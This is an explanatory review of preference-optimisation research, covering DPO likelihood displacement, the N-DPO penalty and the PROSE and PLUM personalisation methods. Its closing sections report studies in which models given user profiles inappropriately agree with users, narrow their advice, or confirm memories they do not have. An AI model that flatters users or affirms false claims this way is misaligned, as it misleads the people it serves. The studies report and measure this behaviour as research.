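DPO can widen the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one while making both less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues called this likelihood displacement. Their formal definition requires only that preferred answers become less likely on average while the training loss falls, but the rejected answers usually become less likely too.

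Since a model's probabilities must add up to 1, some other answer has to become more likely. That is harmless if the other answer is just as good. But when they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" and some other answers became more likely. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to others, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. They traced the problem to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations, and removing those pairs largely prevented it.

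*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, which Apple presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, looks for the cause in the normalising term. Shawn Im of the University of Wisconsin–Madison did the work at Apple, and Metcalf is the last author. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model's probabilities always add up to 1, so the normalising term should stay at 1 throughout training. But the term cancels out of DPO's loss, so the loss doesn't keep it there.

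Their example has three possible answers, A, B and C, with starting likelihoods of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Training uses one label, that B is better than A, and never includes C. Suppose A falls to 0.1 and B to 0.2. B is now twice as likely as A, which fits the label, but the three likelihoods add up to only 0.6. Dividing each by that total gives A 17 percent, B 33 percent and C 50 percent. C has gained 20 points without being judged, while B, the preferred answer, has gained only 3.

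A real language model's likelihoods never add up to 0.6, because its last step rescales them to add up to 1, so C would rise as soon as A and B fell. The example separates the drop from the rescaling to show where the probability goes. If A and B had kept their combined 0.7, the same two-to-one ratio would have put A at 0.23 and B at 0.47, and C would have stayed at 0.3.

### A penalty for losing probability

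Im and colleagues add a penalty that discourages the combined likelihood of the two answers from changing:

penalty = λ × (log [ (p(A) + p(B)) / (p_ref(A) + p_ref(B)) ])²

In the example, when the total falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the squared logarithm is 0.72, and the penalty is λ times that. If the total stays at 0.7, the penalty is zero. For real answers, p is the length-normalised likelihood, π(y|x)^(1/|y|), where |y| is the number of tokens. Without this adjustment, an answer of several hundred tokens would have such a low probability that small changes would dominate the penalty. But the adjusted values are no longer the probabilities of whole answers, so holding their sum steady only roughly preserves the probability of the pair.

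Adding the penalty to a length-normalised version of DPO gives N-DPO. Im and colleagues also added it to SimPO, which replaces the implicit reward with the answer's average log-likelihood per token:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y|x)

SimPO also requires the preferred answer to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin. Meng and colleagues designed it to work without the starting model, which saves memory, and it beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. N-SimPO is somewhat less simple because its penalty compares the trained model with the starting one.

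Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and compared the two new methods with four others. DPO+SFT adds a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, and DPOP adds one that penalizes drops in their likelihood. The table gives each model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by a language model. The number in brackets is the change from the starting model in average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

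| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.17 | 18.84 | 4.50 |
| DPO | 23.66 (−2.80) | 21.72 (−3.25) | 8.96 (−1.58) |
| N-DPO | 25.48 (−0.98) | 24.97 (+3.04) | 9.88 (+0.72) |
| SimPO | 26.34 (−3.27) | 26.74 (+1.14) | 5.15 (−0.73) |
| N-SimPO | 26.05 (−3.41) | 25.54 (+3.69) | 8.70 (−4.81) |
| DPO+SFT | 20.11 (+3.88) | 4.12 (+0.53) | 2.69 (−4.89) |
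| DPOP | 18.22 (+0.81) | 15.92 (+1.38) | 4.42 (+1.28) |

The paper's best evidence is that N-DPO beats DPO on both measures for all three models. The improvement is clearest on Llama, where DPO lowers the benchmark average and N-DPO raises it. The paper describes the increase in Llama's win rate as more than 20 percent, but the increase from 21.72 to 24.97 is about 15 percent.

The case for N-SimPO is much weaker. It lowers the win rate slightly on Mistral and Llama. On OLMo it raises the win rate but scores 4.81 points lower on the benchmarks, which Im and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of applying SimPO to OLMo. Ordinary SimPO has a higher win rate than N-DPO on Mistral and Llama. For someone who mainly wants to preserve Mistral's general abilities, DPO+SFT is a better choice than N-DPO because it raises the benchmark average by 3.88 points, while N-DPO lowers it by 0.98.

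N-DPO differs from DPO in its length normalisation as well as its penalty. An appendix isolates the penalty by setting λ to zero, which lowers the win rate by 0.7 to 1.9 points, depending on the model. On Llama, the win rate is 28.50 without the penalty and 29.41 with it. These scores don't match the 24.97 in the main results. The appendix also has no score for ordinary DPO, so it is unclear how much of N-DPO's advantage comes from length normalisation alone.

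### A few tokens account for most of the fall

DPO can make good answers less likely even as the model's writing improves. Im and colleagues found that a small number of tokens account for much of the fall in likelihood. On Llama, the log-likelihood of most tokens changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each answer typically fell by about 10, making it some 22,000 times less likely. On Mistral, the 4.9 percent of tokens that fell most account for about two thirds of the net drop, and on OLMo 1.8 percent of tokens account for a similar share. Full stops, line breaks and words such as "the" are common among these tokens, and a model can avoid one of them at a particular point and still write well.

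Im and colleagues say the penalty mitigates these extreme falls, which is true on Llama but not on Mistral, where they averaged 6.0 with N-DPO and 4.1 with DPO. On OLMo, the extreme falls were smaller on average with N-DPO but more numerous, and the average token lost more likelihood than with DPO. N-DPO's learning rate was about three times DPO's on all three models because Im and colleagues chose the best settings for each method separately. The higher rate may explain the larger falls, but it makes the penalty's own effect harder to isolate.

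N-DPO's implicit reward is somewhat more accurate than DPO's. On Llama, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent on UltraFeedback and from 68.2 to 75.0 on HelpSteer2, a dataset the model hadn't trained on, but fell from 59.6 to 58.7 on HH-RLHF. On OLMo, it rose on all three datasets, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Im and colleagues didn't train an explicit reward model for comparison, so their results don't show whether N-DPO closes the gap that Lin and colleagues found.

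The penalty adds another setting to tune, λ, although reward accuracy changed little across the values Im and colleagues tried. They say the analysis and penalty don't extend to online training, where the model keeps learning from newly generated answers, or to methods such as KTO, which learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable. A title search found no published response to the paper.

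## Can a language model learn what one particular user wants?

Explicit reward models and DPO both produce one ranking of answers for everybody, including people who disagree with it. Since 2024, Metcalf has co-written three papers on assistants that learn from an individual user. In two of them, a language model writes a description of the user's preferences and then follows it. The third stores the user's past conversations in the model's weights.

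### How a single reward model handles disagreement

A reward model usually receives the prompt and the answer, but no information about who judged them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that training on labels pooled from different people amounts to a vote under the Borda count, in which an answer's score depends on how often it beats each of the others.

Suppose 100 people judge three answers, and every pair comes up equally often. Sixty people rank the answers A, B, C, and the other forty rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with B and 60 percent with C, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, which adds up to 1.4. The reward model therefore puts B first, although 60 people prefer A to B. C is nobody's first choice, but removing it from the data would put A first.

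In experiments in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), reward models often separated contested answers about as decisively as answers that annotators agreed on, even after training on every annotator's label. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two answers that split people evenly should get similar rewards. A policy trained on the models' rewards gets no signal that the choice was a matter of taste. Such splits are likely when users are diverse. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, led by Hannah Rose Kirk, in which preferences about AI answers varied with the person and the context.

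### PREDICT: writing the preferences down

Stéphane Aroca-Ouellette, of the University of Colorado Boulder, worked on the written-description approach during an internship at Apple, with Mackraz, Theobald and Metcalf. They started from CIPHER, a 2024 method by Ge Gao and colleagues in which a language model looks at a user's edits to its draft and infers the user's preferences in a single step. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, argued that one step tends to produce generic descriptions. Their method tests a description by writing with it:

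1. The user completes a task, such as summarising an article. The assistant writes its own version, using preferences inferred from up to five earlier examples.
2. If the two versions differ, the language model revises the description to account for the difference, and the assistant tries again. This can happen up to three times.
3. The language model splits the description into components. For example, "write as if the events could happen with emojis interspersed" becomes "write using conditional expressions" and "use emojis".
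4. The language model rates how well each of the user's examples supports each component, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to 2 (strongly confirms). It drops a component that averages below 0.25, but only after checking at least two examples.

Splitting the description makes the last step safer, because one wrong component no longer takes a correct one down with it.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues first tested PREDICT in a gridworld, a simulated board of 5 by 5 squares with seven coloured shapes on it. Each of ten simulated users likes one colour and one shape and dislikes one of each. A user who likes yellow and circles might collect a yellow triangle and a blue circle, but also a green pentagon that was on the way. The language model has to work out from a text account of such trips which objects the user wanted. The assistant then earns a point for each liked colour or shape it collects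 and loses a point for each disliked one.

The reported gain of 66.2 percent is a difference in points on a scale where an agent that knows nothing about the user scores 0 and one that knows the user's true preferences scores 100. PREDICT scored about 69, and behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the user's moves, scored about 3. The gap mostly reflects how little a network can learn from a handful of trips. A simpler version of PREDICT that inferred the preferences in one step, without checking them, scored about 61, so the extra steps added about 8 points.

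### A writing test with simulated users

The second test was PLUME (Preference Learning from User Memos and Emails), which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues adapted from Gao's benchmark, PRELUDE. In PRELUDE, the user edits the assistant's draft, and the assistant loses more points for more extensive edits. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found problems with both the editing and the scoring. When a draft about hot dogs was wrongly in question-and-answer form, a simulated user who wanted a children's style made the wording childlike but left the questions in. The edit counts were also unreliable. Two haikus written from the same instructions were 17 edits apart, but one of them was only 16 edits from an ordinary sentence.

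In PLUME, the user and the assistant therefore write separately. GPT-4o stands in for the users, as a synthetic labeller does for a person in the robot experiments. Each user has four preferences that a language model wouldn't follow by default, such as being sharply critical or using parenthetical asides. GPT-4o also rates how clearly the assistant's text shows each preference, from −2 to 2, and the score is the average of these ratings.

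PREDICT's 41.0 percent gain over CIPHER is again a difference in points on the 0-to-100 scale, averaged over summaries and emails. Most of the gain came from better prompts. A stripped-down PREDICT, which works on the same principle as CIPHER but gives the language model new instructions, scored about 31 points higher than CIPHER. Repeatedly revising the inferred preferences, splitting them into parts and checking them added the other 10.

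In-context learning is a much simpler method, in which the prompt includes the user's earlier texts and a request for something in the same style. It scored about the same as PREDICT on emails (1.11 against 1.10) and higher on summaries (1.07 against 0.78). Using both together worked best.

### PROSE: learning from writing samples

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a revised method called PROSE. PROSE allows up to five rounds of revision and collects components from every round, so it can keep a good component that a later revision drops. It then checks all the components against the user's earlier samples.

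One of the simulated users wants rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, third-person narrative and the style of a tweet. This user might summarise a forum post as "Her neighbour drums until 3 A.M. EVERY night. Who does that? 🥁 #NoSleep". The assistant, with no description of the user's preferences yet, might write "A woman is losing sleep because her neighbour plays the drums at night, and she would like some advice."

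In the paper's log for this user, the first comparison of the two versions produces a description of the user's preferences: rhetorical questions, capitals, brevity, emojis or symbols, and emotional impact. The second round adds hashtags, and the third limits them to one or two. If the next post is about a missing suitcase, the assistant might write "The airline lost his suitcase AGAIN. How hard can it be? 🧳 #LostLuggage".

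After five rounds, the description in the log still doesn't mention tweets or the third person. It lists features of a tweet instead, which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say is typical when a preference concerns the overall form of a text. The checking step can also be too strict. It correctly removed "include personal details about characters", which fitted only one sample. But it also removed "use rhetorical questions sparingly" because the user asked more than a few, even though the user did want rhetorical questions.

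They tested PROSE with four language models (Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on nine simulated users, each of whom provided five writing samples. These are the averages over the four models:

| Method | How well the text fits the user (−2 to 2) | How close the description is to the true preferences (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | −1.00 | 0 |
| CIPHER, using one earlier example | 0.14 | 1.44 |
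| One-step inference with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 1.49 |
| In-context learning | 1.37 | no description |
| PROSE and in-context learning | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| True preferences | 1.83 | 3.87 |

The 33 percent improvement over CIPHER in the abstract is also a difference of 33 points on the 0-to-100 scale. About 21 of those points come from the prompts and 12 from the method. Within the method, repeated revision adds far more than checking, which adds less than 2 points.

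According to the abstract, PROSE also infers preferences more accurately, but the evidence for this is weak. Its descriptions were barely closer to the true preferences than CIPHER's, and on emails they were further away (1.47 against 1.67). A score of 1.49 falls between "slightly similar" and "moderately similar". PROSE's descriptions clearly led to better writing, perhaps because a list of a tweet's features can produce a decent tweet even if it doesn't resemble the phrase "write in the style of a tweet".

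In-context learning beat PROSE on average, but the gap depended on the model. PROSE's writing score rose from 0.67 with the smallest model to 1.35 with GPT-4o, about the same as the 1.32 that in-context learning scored with GPT-4o. Combining the two methods with GPT-4o produced the "up to 9%" gain over in-context learning cited in the abstract. With the smallest model, the combination did slightly worse than in-context learning alone.

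A description has advantages that these scores don't measure. Users can read and correct it, and it takes up about a tenth as much of the prompt as the samples do. But PROSE uses about six times as many tokens to produce a description as one-step inference does.

GPT-4o wrote the users' samples, graded the results and, in one condition, also acted as the assistant, so a style that GPT-4o easily recognises could score well without suiting a person. A small human study provides some reassurance. Its sixteen participants preferred PROSE combined with in-context learning to in-context learning alone 69.4 percent of the time, and to CIPHER 91.8 percent of the time. But the texts they compared were written for four of the simulated preference sets, and none of them tried an assistant that had learned from their own writing. Real people also rarely write with four exaggerated habits at once.

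### PLUM: remembering past conversations

PLUM is a method for making a language model remember what it has discussed with a user. It is unrelated to PLUME, despite the similar name. Lucie Charlotte Magister, of the University of Cambridge, led the work as an intern at Apple. Many assistants remember by retrieval, which means searching stored conversations and copying relevant ones into the prompt. In *On the Way to LLM Personalization*, Magister, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) instead trained the model to remember the conversations, so that they could be deleted afterwards.

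Retraining a whole model for every user would cost too much, so PLUM trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaves the original weights alone. The adapter changes each weight matrix W by adding the product of two much thinner matrices:

new W = W + scale × (B × A)

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With the adapter size that Magister and colleagues chose, B and A together contain about 131,000.

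For each conversation, the model writes questions and answers about what was said. It also writes questions about related things that never came up, because without them it learns to say yes to everything. The adapter trains on one conversation's questions ten times before moving on to the next. Each training example also includes standard instructions, which are the same every time and easy to learn, so PLUM gives the question and answer ten times as much weight:

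loss = error on the instructions + 10 × error on the question and answer

Magister and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with 100 conversations, each consisting of a real person's prompt and one generated reply. For each conversation, they asked the model two new questions of the form "Did we discuss…?", one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. The untrained model always answered no, so it scored 50 percent. PLUM scored 81.5 percent. Retrieval scored 83.5 percent when it searched the same questions and answers and 86.5 percent when it searched the full conversations.

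"Competitive" is a fair description of the first comparison, where the gap is four questions out of 200, but a more generous one of the second, where PLUM got ten fewer right. PLUM is sensitive to its settings. Accuracy fell to 75.0 percent without a general instruction called a system prompt, and to 41.0 percent with the system prompt but without the extra weight on questions and answers. Training twenty times on each conversation instead of ten made the model incoherent. Magister and colleagues found no sign that new conversations erased old ones, but the model never learned some conversations.

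Remembering a topic is also not the same as knowing what a user wants. PLUM could have learned that a user once asked about running shoes without learning whether the user liked the answer. Magister and colleagues present PLUM as a step toward assistants that repeat themselves less, but they didn't test whether the memory improved later conversations.

### When should an assistant adapt?

Metcalf, Magister and ter Hoeve organised the PALS workshop with Andrew Silva of Apple and Clemencia Siro of the Dutch research institute CWI. It took place on 9 November 2025 at the language-processing conference EMNLP in Suzhou, China, with Apple as a sponsor. In their introduction to PALS's *Tailoring AI* (2025), the organisers distinguish passive personalisation, where the model learns by observing the user, from active personalisation, where the user directly guides it. PROSE learns passively from writing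 samples, but a user who edits the description it produces is personalising actively.

The organisers left open how and when to personalise, and which of the two approaches to use. They also asked how far models should adapt to individuals at all. Their topics included the risks that a personalised model might create an echo chamber or limit what users explore, and they called for studies with real users. Diyi Yang of Stanford University addressed control in a keynote. She covered a system that infers preferences from recordings of people's screens and another that lets people choose and manage the knowledge a model draws on.

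Gârbacea's *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes a much stronger case for adapting models to individual users. When training pools everyone's preferences, a user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them badly in all three. Gârbacea argues that personalisation can help these users without making anyone else worse off. PROSE is among the methods the paper cites.

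Gârbacea accepts that a model with a detailed profile of someone could manipulate them or keep confirming their views, and that regulators would find it harder to audit a model that behaves differently for everyone. Gârbacea proposes that a model may adapt its tone, format and level of detail, but needs safeguards on sensitive topics and must give everyone the same facts and safety information. Gârbacea also notes that pooled training affects opinion too, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

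These limits only work if information about the user doesn't change the facts a model states, and in current models it often does. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the rise.

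Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also studied echo chambers in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They put 100 requests for advice to models on behalf of 50 personas, then checked which useful suggestions each persona never received. Across 13 models, profiles and stored memories worsened this narrowing by 41.7 percent on average and sycophancy by 61.7 percent. Models also mentioned personal details when answering questions to which those details were irrelevant, such as maths problems.

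Both studies used profiles with details such as background or beliefs, whereas PROSE's descriptions in PLUME cover only style. An instruction like "Use short, punchy sentences" seems much less likely to make a model agree with a false claim. But PROSE has no rule that keeps opinions out of the description. If a user's emails consistently dismiss a medical treatment, that attitude could pass the consistency check as easily as a fondness for emojis, though none of these experiments tested that case.

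A model trained with PLUM sometimes confirms a memory that it doesn't have, which *OP-Bench* (2026) includes as a form of sycophancy. PLUM trains against this with questions about topics that never came up, but the model still answered yes to 8 percent of them.

Metcalf and co-authors discuss risks in all three papers. In the two with Aroca-Ouellette, they warn that inferring someone's preferences could invade their privacy and say that developers should do so only with the user's explicit consent. In the PLUM paper, they warn that an attacker might extract personal information from the trained weights, and that identifying details could bias what the model writes. Consent is easier to withdraw when preferences are stored as a written description, because a user can delete a line from it but can't find and delete one conversation in an adapter's weights.
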